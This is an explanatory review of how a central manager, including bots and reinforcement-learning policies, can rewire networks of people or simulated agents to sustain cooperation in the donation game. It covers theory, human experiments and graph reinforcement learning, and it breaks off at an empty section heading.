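# Network intervention: how a central manager can sustain cooperation in a networked population

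## What a manager of a networked population can observe and change

Network intervention means using or changing the connections among people, organisations or machines to change how they behave. Medical researchers ask the doctors whom colleagues most often name as leaders to promote a new practice. A consulting firm builds contacts between two groups of staff who never talk to each other. A social media company's software recommends new connections to its users. Valente (2012) reviewed this kind of work in *Network Interventions*, and much of it aimed to spread habits that benefit whoever adopts them.

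Cooperation is harder to spread, because the agent that cooperates takes a loss while the agents around it benefit. Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025), in *Collective cooperative intelligence*, define a social dilemma as a situation in which each actor gains by being selfish, but all would be better off if everyone cooperated. Fisheries, public infrastructure and the atmosphere all have this form. In many such cases an agent interacts with only a few others, and a network describes who interacts with whom. Its nodes are the agents, its links join pairs that interact, and a node's degree is its number of links. A network is regular if every node has the same degree.

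The manager is an outside decision-maker that watches such a network and intervenes in it. Papers also call it a planner, social planner or system manager. What a manager can achieve depends on what the agents would do if left alone.

### The donation game

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators each receive R, and two defectors each receive P. If only one player defects, the defector receives T and the cooperator receives S. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. Defecting then gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, although both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the donation game, a simple case, a cooperator incurs a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, with b > c, and a defector incurs no cost. In the notation of *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network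 systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026), R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0.

In each round, every agent on the network either cooperates with all its neighbours or defects against all of them. A cooperator with k neighbours, i of whom cooperate, earns bi − ck. A defector with j cooperating neighbours earns bj.

In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (2023), McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues had people play this game for real money with c = 0.05 and b = 0.10. An agent with five cooperating neighbours receives 5 × 0.10 = 0.50 in a round. If it cooperates too, it pays 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 and keeps 0.25. If it defects, it keeps all 0.50. Defecting gains the agent 0.25 and costs its neighbours 0.50 in total.

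| Cooperating neighbours out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator's payoff | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Defector's payoff | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Within each column, the defector earns ck = 0.25 more than the cooperator. A cooperator can earn more than a defector only if the two are in different columns and the cooperator has the better neighbours.

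### Imitation, and how clusters resist it

Most models of these populations assume that agents learn by imitation. *Adaptive Network Intervention for Complex Systems* (Chen and Heydari, 2024) uses a typical version. After each round, an agent has some probability of looking at one of its neighbours, and it copies that neighbour's behaviour if the neighbour earned more in total. These agents do not reason about the future or the group.

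A single defector in a regular network of cooperators with degree 5 and the payoffs above earns 0.50. Each of its neighbours has four cooperating neighbours and earns 0.15, so any of them that compares payoffs with the defector will copy it. If two do, the original defector's payoff drops to 0.30, which is still more than any cooperator earns, and a new defector with four cooperating neighbours earns 0.40. The spread of defection therefore lowers the payoffs of existing defectors but exposes more cooperators to exploitation. If everyone defects, all payoffs are zero, and imitation alone cannot restore cooperation because there is no cooperator left to copy.

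Clusters of cooperators can survive because, as the table shows, a cooperator with enough cooperating neighbours earns more than a defector with few. For example, a cooperator at the edge of a cluster, with four cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour, earns 0.15. If that defector has no other cooperating neighbours, it earns 0.10 and will switch to cooperation if it compares the two payoffs. With these payoffs, a cooperator earns more than a defector whenever it has at least three more cooperating neighbours than the defector does.

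This pattern is generally called assortment, the tendency of similar individuals to be neighbours. Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, measure it as the average fraction of cooperators among a cooperator's neighbours minus the average fraction among a defector's neighbours. On a regular network, cooperators earn more than defectors on average exactly when this difference exceeds c/b. In the example the threshold is one half, which is a lot of assortment.

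### When a fixed network is enough

How much assortment does copying produce without help? Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, found an answer that fits on one line. On a regular network, selection favours cooperation if

b/c > k.

Selection "favours" cooperation here if a single cooperator, placed at random among N − 1 defectors, has a greater than 1/N chance of its behaviour taking over the whole population. If behaviour made no difference to success, the chance would be exactly 1/N. In a population of 100 the threshold is therefore 1%, so a network can favour cooperation even when most lone cooperators die out.

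The derivation assumes a copying rule that biologists call death–birth updating. A random individual dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place, with chances in proportion to their fitness. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, restate this as social learning, in which a random agent reconsiders its behaviour and picks among its neighbours' behaviours with chances in proportion to their success. The derivation also assumes weak selection, meaning that the game affects an agent's success only slightly compared with everything else in its life.

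An agent that is reconsidering its behaviour contributes equally to the payoffs of a neighbouring cooperator and a neighbouring defector, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them. Ohtsuki and colleagues use pair approximation, which tracks how often linked agents share a behaviour rather than the whole network, to show that the cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperating neighbour than the defector. That extra neighbour adds b to the cooperator's payoff, while cooperating with all k of its own neighbours subtracts ck. This gives the rule that the cooperator does better if b > ck. Adding links increases ck but leaves the advantage at one neighbour, so sparse networks favour cooperation more than dense ones.

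The worked example fails because its benefit-to-cost ratio is 2, below its degree of 5. The average cooperator in that competition falls short by 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15. Even a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, would only break even at this ratio. To pass at degree 5, the benefit would have to rise above 0.25 or the cost fall below 0.02.

The rule is less certain outside its assumptions. Ohtsuki and colleagues also derived it for populations much larger than the degree. Their simulations, with 100 and 500 agents and average degrees from 2 to 10, suggest that b/c > k is necessary but not quite sufficient, and the fit is worse on irregular networks with many links. The way agents copy each other matters more. If agents weigh their own current behaviour along with their neighbours', the condition tightens to b/c > k + 2. If instead a successful agent imposes its behaviour on a random neighbour,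 no ratio is high enough to favour cooperation, because only payoffs at the boundary between cooperators and defectors then count, and cooperators always lose there. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (2026), a review, still gives b/c > k as the condition for regular networks under death–birth updating. For other networks, *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* (2026) derives a critical ratio from the behaviour of random walks on the links, so each network has its own threshold. The rule is at best a guide for models like Chen and Heydari's, which are far from weak selection because agents copy any neighbour that earned more, however small the difference.

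The evidence that fixed networks sustain cooperation among people is mixed, though stronger than it once looked. Rand and colleagues placed 1,163 online participants on rings and set both the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) and the number of neighbours (k) at 2, 4 or 6. Over 15 rounds, cooperation settled at a stable level where b/c exceeded k and kept falling where it did not. When the experimenters shuffled everyone's position each round, cooperation decayed even at favourable ratios, so stable cooperation depended on players keeping the same neighbours. Rand and colleagues point out that most earlier experiments in which fixed networks failed to help did not meet the condition that b/c exceed k; one used a ratio of 3 on a lattice where each player had 4 neighbours. Two earlier experiments did meet it and still found no stable cooperation, but Rand and colleagues attribute this to design features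 that make those experiments hard to interpret. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) analysed the choices of 400 players and noted that people on networks had cooperated substantially less than models predict. The assumption that people imitate the successful is convenient, but it probably describes only part of what they do.

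Where the condition fails, we should expect cooperation to decay. McKee and colleagues ran groups of 16 people at a ratio of 2, at which no connected regular network of that size can meet the condition. Cooperation began at 69.5% across their groups, and by round 15 it had fallen to 42.8% in the groups whose links never changed.

### The manager's loop

A manager repeatedly observes the network and the agents' actions, makes a change, and lets the agents respond and adapt. In McKee and colleagues' experiments, the manager saw every link and each player's latest choice, then recommended links to make or break. The players accepted or rejected each recommendation before the next round. In Chen and Heydari's simulations, the agents play, the manager adds or deletes a link, and the agents then imitate one another. Much of this manager's usefulness comes from seeing the whole system, while each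 agent sees only its neighbours.

The problem is hard because the agents adapt. Cutting a link between two defectors has no immediate effect on payoffs in the donation game, but it may matter a good deal later if one of them becomes a cooperator. A manager that judged each change by the next round's payoffs would miss this later effect.

Specifying a manager means stating its objective, budget and authority. The objective is the quantity it tries to raise, such as the total payoff of all agents (social welfare), the share of cooperators, or a combination that also counts inequality. The budget is what it can spend. *Speaking of Opinions* (Estrada, Glendinning and Nugent, 2026) combines objective and budget by describing controllers that minimise the squared distance of everyone's opinion from a target plus a weight ν times the squared effort spent on moving them. With a larger ν, the controller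 uses less effort.

Authority is the number and kind of changes that the manager may make at each step. Chen and Heydari's manager may make one binding change to a link per step and may not disconnect the network. A population of 20 has 190 possible links and a game lasts 100 steps, so the manager can change at most 100 of them. McKee and colleagues' manager faced no such limit on the network's shape, but it could only recommend changes, which members of the population could easily refuse.

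Agents can also police one another. Barfuss and colleagues contrast outside authorities, which change incentives through taxes, subsidies or penalties, with bottom-up arrangements in which peers punish defectors or return favours. Rewiring can also be bottom-up. In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011), participants who could often change their own links dropped defectors and sought out cooperators, and cooperation stayed high. It failed when links changed infrequently. Each participant looked after their own neighbourhood, whereas a manager pursues an objective for the whole population and does not play the game. There may be no one who can fill that role. Barfuss and colleagues observe that no single outside actor has the power to enforce cooperation on the climate.

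### Three levers

The payoff bi − ck helps identify what a manager can change. Rewiring alters k, the number of neighbours an agent has, and i, the number of them who cooperate. A manager can also act on chosen nodes, by changing the incentives of particular agents or by placing embedded agents, whose behaviour it fixes, among the others. Fu and colleagues call the use of embedded agents "immersive control" because the influence comes from inside the network, although the decision about how many to place is made outside it. Finally, a manager can change what cooperation is worth by allocating rewards or resources. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) models a network in which each agent sits at the centre of a resource pool that it shares with its neighbours. Cooperators contribute to the pools,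 the pools grow, and the manager decides only how to divide each one. The links do not change, and the agents still choose and copy for themselves.

Valente divides network interventions into four strategies. In the first, called individuals, a programme selects people by their position in the network, most often opinion leaders. Segmentation targets whole groups whose members need to change together, such as an office adopting a new technical standard. Induction encourages contact along existing links, for instance by asking participants to recruit their friends. Alteration changes the network itself by adding or removing nodes or links, or by rewiring existing links.

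Changing links is plainly alteration in Valente's scheme. Work on chosen nodes falls under individuals when the manager influences existing members, and under alteration when it inserts new ones. The scheme has no separate category for resource allocation, probably because Valente builds on the theory of how innovations spread. That theory usually deals with people who have not yet encountered a new idea or been persuaded of it, whereas a defector among cooperators has already encountered cooperation and benefits from it without cooperating.

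Some of Valente's practical advice still applies. Working through leaders suits a highly centralised network but helps little in a decentralised one, and a badly fragmented network needs new links first. Altering a network is probably harder than using the existing one, because people form links for many reasons. Leaders have a stake in the status quo, so people who bridge separate groups may be better allies for a controversial change. People also usually resist programmes they see as driven by a central authority.

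### How a manager can learn what to do

With 20 agents there are 2 to the power of 190 possible networks, too many to work out the best change for each. Several research groups therefore use reinforcement learning to train the manager's policy, the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. The learner observes the system, acts and receives a reward, such as the population's total payoff. It tries to maximise the sum of rewards over time, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ to the power t, where the discount factor γ is usually a little below 1. Because future rewards count, it can learn to accept a loss now for more cooperation later. In Q-learning, which Chen and Heydari use for their hierarchical manager, a neural network estimates Q(o, a), the total discounted reward to expect after taking action a on observing o. After each step, training moves the estimate towards r +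 γ max Q(o′, a′), which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action at the next observation. The learner sometimes acts at random so that it also tries actions it currently rates low. McKee and colleagues instead use an actor–critic method, in which a neural network outputs the probability of each action and a forecast of future reward. Their training runs lasted up to 50 million rounds, more than any human group could play, so they used simulated players. A policy trained this way can inherit the simulation's errors.

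The neural network also needs a way to take a network of agents as input, and a graph neural network provides one. Each node starts with a list of numbers that describe it, such as whether the agent cooperated in the last round. In each layer, every node receives a message computed from each neighbour's numbers, combines the messages, for example by averaging them, and updates its own numbers. After one layer a node's description reflects its neighbours, and after two it also reflects its neighbours' neighbours. Chen and Heydari use two layers, and warn that with too many the descriptions of different nodes become indistinguishable. The final descriptions can be used to compute a Q-value for each node, or a readout step can merge them into one description of the whole network. Training adjusts the message and update functions along with the rest of the policy. These functions are the same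 at every node, so they can run on a larger or differently shaped network without being redesigned, though a policy learned on one network may not choose well on another.

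## Changing who is linked to whom in groups of people

With b = 0.10 and c = 0.05, a cooperator with four cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour earns 0.15 a round. If it cuts its link to the defector, it no longer bears the 0.05 cost of helping a neighbour who gives nothing back, and its earnings rise to 0.20. The defector loses 0.10. The cooperator also now sees all of its neighbours cooperating.

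Rewiring can protect cooperators, take partners away from defectors, and change the behaviour that each person sees. The last effect could matter a good deal, because many people are conditional cooperators, who cooperate as long as enough of those around them do. It could influence even someone who ignored their earnings. But cutting a link between a cooperator and a defector lowers the group's total payoff by b − c = 0.05 a round until somebody's behaviour changes, because the defector was gaining more from the link than the cooperator was losing.

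### When people choose their own partners

Later work on managers borrows much of its design from the 2011 experiment by Rand and colleagues, in which participants dropped defectors and sought out cooperators without a manager. Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013) re-analysed the data and describe the design in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*. Participants played in groups of about 20, and a cooperator paid 50 points for each neighbour, who then received 100. The experimenters created a fifth of all possible links at random, which gave a typical player about four neighbours. After every round there was an 80% chance of another, so games lasted five rounds on average.

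In one condition, the software picked 30% of all pairs at random after each round and told one member of each pair what the other had just done. That person alone could then form the link if it was missing or break it if it existed. A slower condition did the same with 10% of pairs, and in a third condition the links never changed. Cooperation fell over time in the fixed groups and the 10% groups, but held steady in the 30% groups. The fixed groups had a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 2 and about four neighbours per person (k), so they did not meet the condition b/c > k and their decline was expected. In the 30% groups, cooperators were more likely to form and keep links with other cooperators, which made cooperation worthwhile. In the Harvard Gazette's *Nice guys can finish first* (2011), Rand added that people who had started out defecting were twice as likely to become cooperative after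 others shunned them.

People also seemed to copy their neighbours. In data pooled over all rounds, defectors in every condition were more likely to switch to cooperation if a larger share of their neighbours had cooperated. Even so, Jordan and colleagues conclude that in the more dynamic networks only defection spread from neighbour to neighbour, while people switched to cooperation fairly often whatever their neighbours did. They guess that a player who expects new links has a reason to look attractive to strangers, even if most of the player's current neighbours are defectors.

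Fehl, van der Post and Semmann (2011), in *Co-evolution of behaviour and social network structure promotes human cooperation*, also found more cooperation when people could break links, using a different game in which participants played a separate game with each partner. Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, objected that players in the 2011 design had to take whichever partner the software offered and could not refuse a new link. They let people in groups of 24 choose whom to approach and whom to drop, and both players had to agree to a new link. When players could change partners every round or every third round, cooperation stayed between 80% and 100% for most of the 12 rounds, then dropped steeply near the end.

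Cooperators in these groups seldom punished anyone. Only 10% of link changes were deletions, and when players could change partners every round, cooperators accepted roughly 40% of the proposals they received from defectors. Assortment arose mostly because cooperators avoided new links with defectors and defectors rarely approached cooperators. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the payoffs. A cooperator earned 4 points from a link to another cooperator and lost only 1 from a link to a defector, so a player with one change to make gained more by adding a cooperator than by cutting a defector. When they raised that loss to 5 points and made linked defectors lose points too, cooperators did cut defectors off, and cooperation was higher and lasted longer.

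In the donation game, a cooperator gains b − c from a new cooperating neighbour and saves c by dropping a defector. These amounts are equal when b = 2c, the ratio used in most of the experiments with managers. At that ratio, a cooperator who can make one change has no clear reason to prefer cutting a link to adding one, so a manager that offers only the option to cut could plausibly lead cooperators to choose cutting.

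Too many chances to change links can weaken cooperation. In *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013) tested nine rewiring rates on 1,529 people in 90 groups. The rates ranged from no pairs to all pairs each round, and cooperation held up best when 70% of pairs could be rewired. At low rates, players had too few partners and linked to anyone, including defectors. At 100%, defectors relinked to cooperators faster than cooperators could cut the links, and some cooperators gave up and defected. The best rate probably depends on the rules, since here too a player could form a link without the other's consent. At 30%, cooperation visibly declined in these 15-round games, although that rate had been enough in the 2011 experiment, whose games were on average a third as long.

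Some cooperation also has to exist before changing links can protect it. Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado (2023), in *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, simulated two agents that learned both how to play a Prisoner's Dilemma and when to stay connected. When both agents learned from scratch, cooperation did not emerge, however often they could disconnect. It did emerge when one agent always cooperated and both could disconnect at every step. Ueshima and colleagues conclude that ostracism (linking to cooperators and cutting off defectors) reinforces existing cooperation but cannot create it. Human groups usually have some cooperation to build on, because about two thirds of people cooperate in the first round.

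### Bots that suggest whom to drop

In all these experiments with people, either chance or the players themselves decided which links could change. A manager can be more selective. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, tested several ways to select links, with 1,024 people in 64 groups of 16. Each group played 30 rounds without knowing when the game would end. Cooperating cost a player $0.05 per neighbour and gave each neighbour $0.10. In every round, 5% of pairs had the option to make or break their link.

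In most conditions each person also had one extra neighbour, a bot (a program that plays as a member of the network). The bots that intervened always cooperated, and each gave its human neighbour one more option per round, which the person could ignore. This raised the rewiring rate from 5% to 16% in every intervention, and the interventions differed only in the kind of option the bots gave.

| What the bots offered | Cooperation at the start | Cooperation at the end |
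|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| A change to a link chosen at random | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| A new link to a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| A cut to a link with a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

When the bots cooperated but offered no options, or copied their human neighbour's last move, cooperation declined much as it did without bots. By chance, the groups that received offers to cut links started with the lowest cooperation rates, which left them the most room to improve. But they also ended with the highest rates, and their trend was significantly better than in any other condition. Each condition had only eight groups.

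New links between defectors and cooperators did so much harm because they made the cooperators noticeably more likely to defect and barely changed the defectors' behaviour. Shirado and Christakis estimated that a person's chance of cooperating rises with the number and share of cooperating neighbours and falls with the total number of neighbours. The new link gives the cooperator one more neighbour but no more cooperating neighbours. It gives the defector one more cooperating neighbour, but this is roughly cancelled by the increase in total neighbours. Offers to cut such links have the opposite effect. They thinned the network at first, but by the last round it was as dense as in the groups without bots. The groups that received offers to cut were the only ones where the bots helped cooperators to cluster and where cooperators came to earn more than defectors.

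In eight further groups, Shirado and Christakis used a single bot with five links, about as many as an average player. Its rule had three cases:

- If a neighbour had defected, the bot dropped that neighbour and linked itself to a randomly chosen cooperator.
- If a neighbour had cooperated but was linked to a defector, the bot suggested cutting the defector.
- If a neighbour and all of that neighbour's neighbours had cooperated, the bot suggested a link to another cooperator.

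This one bot significantly improved cooperation compared with the groups that had no bot. It spent the early rounds finding cooperators to connect to. Later, more than half of its interventions suggested new links, and it gradually moved to the edge of the network.

Shirado and Christakis find this remarkable, since suggesting new links had done so much damage when the 16 bots did it from the start. They credit how the single bot adapted to its surroundings. That may be right, but the bots also offered links to different people. The 16 bots offered them to everyone, including people who had just defected, while the single bot offered them only to cooperators surrounded by cooperators and so never introduced a defector to anyone.

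The offers to cut links also worked when the experimenters told people which neighbours were bots and which options came from them. In *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks* (2025), however, participants helped significantly less when they knew the network contained bots, largely because they thought bots less deserving of help. That attitude may have mattered less in the link-cutting experiment because each person had only one bot as a neighbour, and the bot contributed mainly by making suggestions about other people.

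### A manager that learned its own rule

People wrote the rules for these bots, but McKee and colleagues trained a manager through reinforcement learning to develop its own. They then tested it in 15-round games. Players did not know how many rounds there would be, and they could reject the manager's recommendations. The manager's graph neural network passed messages along the links between players twice and gave each pair of players a probability that the manager would recommend changing their link.

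The simulated players on which it trained had a simple rule. After the first round, each one cooperated with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = β₀ + β₁s + β₂n + β₃r + θ.

Here s is the player's number of neighbours, n is the number of them who cooperated in the last round, and r is the share who did. The term θ is the player's disposition to cooperate, which varied from player to player. Simulated players accepted a recommendation with one of four fixed probabilities, depending on whether it was to make or break a link and whether the other player had just cooperated. McKee and colleagues fitted all of these numbers to the behaviour of real people. The formula does not include neighbours' earnings, so unlike the agents in most simulations, these players could not copy a neighbour for being successful.

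The data for the fit came from 560 people in groups that also served as comparisons. In the static groups, the manager recommended nothing. In the random groups, it recommended changing 30% of all possible links each round. In the clustering groups, a manager based on Shirado and Christakis's work first recommended that cooperators and defectors separate, then that cooperators link to one another, and added a random 5% of changes. Cooperation started at an average of 69.5%. It fell to 42.8% in the static groups, 57.0% in the random groups and 61.2% in the clustering groups, but rose to 77.7% in the 13 groups under the trained manager. Those 13 groups also became comparatively rich, with little inequality. The result does not seem to depend on a lucky training run, since 30 runs from different starting points produced similar policies.

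What did the manager do? McKee and colleagues counted how often it recommended each possible change.

| Last choices of the two players | If they had no link, it recommended making one | If they had a link, it recommended cutting it |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 99% | 3% |
| One cooperated, one defected | 58% | 50% |
| Both defected | 0% | 100% |

Early in the game, the manager proposed many links between cooperators and defectors (the middle row), and later it increasingly proposed cutting them. The average defector received 1.4 recommendations per round to link to a cooperator in the first four rounds, and 0.9 in the last four. Part of the manager's training reward was the group's capital, and each new link of this kind immediately adds b − c = 0.05 to the group's earnings, even if neither player changes behavior. Training therefore rewarded such links whether or not they reformed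 defectors. This can't fully explain the manager's recommendations, because the immediate gain is just as large in the last round, when it proposed fewer of these links.

The groups ended up as core–periphery networks, with a densely linked centre and sparsely linked outer nodes. Cooperators made up 96.7% of the core, and defectors made up 61.2% of the periphery. Cooperators had about six more neighbours than defectors, and were linked to a mixture of both types. Defectors had few neighbours, nearly all of them cooperators. Assortment was therefore close to zero, whereas the clustering manager had produced positive assortment, as intended.

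A core–periphery shape is unremarkable in itself. Estrada and colleagues describe it as the form that networks with changeable links tend towards in both experiments and simulations. Shirado and colleagues found that cooperators had become more central by the last round across the rewiring rates they tested, including rates at which cooperation was declining. Shape alone may also have little effect on cooperation in human groups. *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2011) compared five fixed networks, ranging from separate cliques to a random network, and found no significant difference in average contributions. Who occupies each position probably matters more, in particular that a defector under the trained manager saw almost nothing but cooperation from its neighbours.

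Neural networks are hard to interpret, so McKee and colleagues tested their interpretation of the trained manager by writing it as a much simpler rule. This rule, the "encouragement" manager, uses only the two players' last choices and the round number. For example, it recommends cutting a link between a cooperator and a defector with probability 4.8% in round 1 and 72.2% in the final round. In 14 new groups, it raised cooperation about as much as the trained manager had and produced the same core–periphery structure.

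Both managers also produced unusually dense networks, and in several groups everyone was linked to everyone. McKee and colleagues tested two more managers to see whether this density explained the results. One reproduced the density of the trained manager's groups but ignored who had cooperated, and cooperation fell over the course of the game in its 12 groups. The other tried to create as many links as possible, and the estimated decline in cooperation per round in its 13 groups was about twice as steep as in the static groups. This fits the earlier finding that larger neighbourhoods make people less cooperative. In a fully linked group of 16, cooperating costs 0.05 for each of 15 neighbours, or 0.75 a round.

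### Bringing defectors in or shutting them out

Shirado and Christakis concluded that a manager should help people to detach from defectors, while McKee and colleagues concluded that it should surround defectors with cooperators. Offering links to cooperators lowered cooperation to 31.7% in one experiment but was part of a strategy that reached 77.7% in the other. Differences in what the two managers did explain much of this apparent conflict.

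The bots only offered new links, and they made the same offer in every round to cooperators and defectors alike. A player who wanted to drop someone had to wait until their pair was among the 5% chosen at random. McKee and colleagues' manager also introduced defectors to cooperators, but mainly in the early rounds, and it recommended cutting half of all existing links between the two. A cooperator who linked to a defector in round 2 had a good chance that the manager would recommend cutting that link by round 12. Shirado and Christakis attribute their bots' failure to the burden on cooperators, which the manager's later cuts relieve.

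Both successful strategies also helped break up groups of defectors. McKee and colleagues' manager recommended cutting every link between two defectors, and Shirado and Christakis's cutting bots gave everyone, including defectors, the option to drop a defecting neighbour. The bots that offered new links left these groups intact, because a defector who accepted gained a cooperating neighbour but kept the defecting ones.

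McKee and colleagues' clustering manager separated cooperators from defectors and joined cooperators together, but it did not target links between defectors. In that respect it resembles the single bot's rule more than the 16 cutting bots, which produced the 79.4%. The gap between 77.7% and 61.2% is therefore good evidence that encouragement beats this form of clustering, but not that it beats offers to cut, because neither team compared those two strategies directly.

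Comparing the cooperation rates of 79.4% and 77.7% in the two experiments doesn't settle the question either. With random changes to links, cooperation stayed at 68.1% after 30 rounds in Shirado and Christakis's groups but fell to 57.0% after 15 rounds in McKee and colleagues' groups. Since roughly the same treatment produced such different results, a gap of two points is not meaningful. The managers also had different powers. Each bot made one offer per round to one person, whereas McKee and colleagues' manager could recommend any number of changes at once.

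Cooperation fell quickly under the bots that offered new links, so a 15-round game would not have prevented the decline. It is harder to say whether encouragement would sustain cooperation for 30 rounds. The encouragement manager grows stricter as the final round approaches, and its designers, unlike the players, knew when that round would come. Anyone using it in a group with no fixed end would have to decide how long the lenient period should last and whether newcomers who defect should get one too.

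Zhu (2026), in *Decision time is associated with future cooperation and social rewiring decisions*, takes a different view of the conflict. Zhu agrees that a new link usually harms a cooperator more than it helps a defector, but argues that linking the two works only if the manager allows for differences between individuals. The encouragement manager is hard to reconcile with this argument, because it had no information about anyone beyond their last choice and still did as well as the neural network. A manager that allowed for individual differences might still do better than either.

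People differ in how long they take to decide. Zhu re-analysed an earlier experiment with 1,462 participants in 80 sessions of the same kind of game, and found that slow deciders were more likely to change their behaviour in the next round. For a typical defector, taking about 2.7 times as long went with 44% higher odds of cooperating in the next round. A manager could therefore introduce cooperators to slow defectors and keep them away from quick ones. However, quick defectors accepted 90.1% of offers to link to a cooperator, against 83.7% for slow defectors. Cooperators accepted only about a fifth of offers to link to a defector. If a new link needs both people's agreement, most of these introductions may fail, and the right to refuse could matter more to this strategy than to one based on cutting links. Zhu did not test any intervention.

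These findings come from online participants playing for a few dollars, in sessions that Shirado and Christakis ran in 2018 and in a study that McKee and colleagues published in 2023. The 14 encouragement groups amount to a successful repeat of the conciliatory strategy, but the team that proposed the strategy also ran the repeat. Newer experiments with the same game do not necessarily bear on the dispute. *Statistical Modeling of Networked Evolutionary Public Goods Games* (2025) describes one from November 2024, again with a benefit of twice the cost, in which groups of six could change their links. Randomly selected participants got the chance to do so, so the experiment concerns how people rewire on their own. A direct test of the two strategies would use the same number of recommendations per round, the same game length, and the same consent requirement for new links.

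Judging from the experiments so far, giving defectors more cooperating neighbours while never removing links is a bad idea. Removing links between defectors looks like a good idea, since both successful strategies did it. It is still unclear whether a defector should keep a few cooperating neighbours or lose them all.

### Why people stop defecting when defecting pays

With the bots that cut links, cooperators ended up earning more than defectors, so people had a financial reason to switch. With McKee and colleagues' manager, cooperation rose even though the average defector earned at least as much as the average cooperator throughout the game. A defector with five cooperating neighbours still earned 0.50 a round, twice what they would have earned by cooperating. If people had copied whoever earned more, or chosen the better payoff for the next round, defection should have spread.

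Payoffs could still be part of the explanation. An agent that imitates compares itself with its neighbours, not with the average cooperator, and a defector on the periphery has neighbours in the core. A cooperator linked to 15 other cooperators earns 0.75, while a defector with five neighbours earns 0.50 and might well copy the cooperator. People may also have looked further ahead than one round. Cooperators had more neighbours, and anyone who noticed this could have accepted a loss now in the hope of more links later, much as Jordan and colleagues suggest. But that hope would have to be strong, because a cooperator needs more than ten neighbours, all cooperating, to earn more than 0.50.

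McKee and colleagues think that a concern for fairness and a wish to conform probably played a part. Someone whose neighbours all cooperate may feel uncomfortable as the only free-rider. A manager trained on simulated players who ignored their neighbours' earnings went on to succeed with real people, which supports this view. But the support is only indirect, because the formula includes the number of neighbours and the number who cooperate, and a player's own earnings depend on both. An experimenter could separate the motives by keeping the neighbourhoods the same and varying what players learn about one another's earnings.

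The strategy leaves defectors better off and relies on them to start cooperating anyway. People in these experiments often did, but agents that copy their highest-earning neighbor might not, so a manager of such agents may need a different rule.

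## Training a manager to choose links in a changing network

In Chen and Heydari's simulations, agents copy neighbours who earn more, and a manager tries to limit the harm this causes by adding or deleting one link per step. Their method, hierarchical graph reinforcement learning, first appeared in October 2024, and a journal version followed in 2025.

Even a small population presents the manager with a huge number of possible situations. The 190 possible links among 20 agents allow 2¹⁹⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁵⁷, networks. The ban on disconnecting the network excludes only a small share of these. *Goal-directed graph construction using reinforcement learning* (Darvariu, Hailes and Musolesi, 2020) puts the number of connected networks on 20 nodes at about 10⁵⁷. Each agent may be a cooperator or a defector, which multiplies the number of situations by about a million. Training consists of 10,000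 games of 100 steps, so the manager meets roughly a million situations. It almost never meets the same one twice, so it has to judge a new situation by its resemblance to earlier ones.

### A node first, then a link

The graph neural network produces that resemblance. Its two layers let a node's description cover nearly the whole population in the starting networks, where each pair has a 50% chance of a link, but at most four other agents in a long chain.

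To reduce the number of actions, Chen and Heydari split each decision between two learners. The first computes a Q-value for each of the 20 nodes and picks the node with the highest. The second does the same for the other 19 nodes. If the two chosen nodes are linked, the manager deletes the link; otherwise, it adds one. Together the learners evaluate 20 + 19 = 39 options instead of 190 pairs of nodes. With 100 agents, they would evaluate 199 options instead of 4,950.

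Choosing a link in two steps, one node at a time, mainly reduces the experience the manager needs, since a computer can easily calculate 190 numbers. In a 100-step game of random choices, a learner picks each node first about five times, but it tries each link only about once every two games. The manager can still reach every link from either end. If the Q-values were exact, the two-step choice would also find the best link, because the best first node is one end of it. When they are imperfect, the manager may make a bad first choice, which rules out 171 of the 190 links.

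Training has two phases. In the first, the program picks nodes at random and trains the second learner to choose which link to change at each one. In the second phase, it keeps that learner fixed and trains the first to choose the node. The reward in both phases is social welfare. Each learner acts at random less often as training proceeds. It stores every step in memory and trains on random samples of those steps, reducing the squared difference between its Q-values and their targets. An older copy of the neural network supplies the estimate of future reward in each target. The program updates this copy only periodically so that the targets do not shift with every training update.

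Training the learners one after the other means that neither has to adapt to changes in the other, but it probably has a drawback. The link learner forms its predictions of the future while nodes are picked at random, and it never revises them, even after the node learner has become competent.

The two-step choice predates Chen and Heydari's work. *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024), a survey, describes an earlier method that picks two nodes and adds or removes the link between them to fool a classifier. *A Bi-Level Framework for Learning to Solve Combinatorial Optimization on Graphs* (2021) also chooses a starting node and then an ending node. Darvariu and colleagues used the idea to add links that make a network harder to break apart. The nodes in that problem have no behaviour, so nothing changes between the manager's moves. Chen and Heydari applied the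 idea to a population that reacts to those moves.

### What the trained manager did

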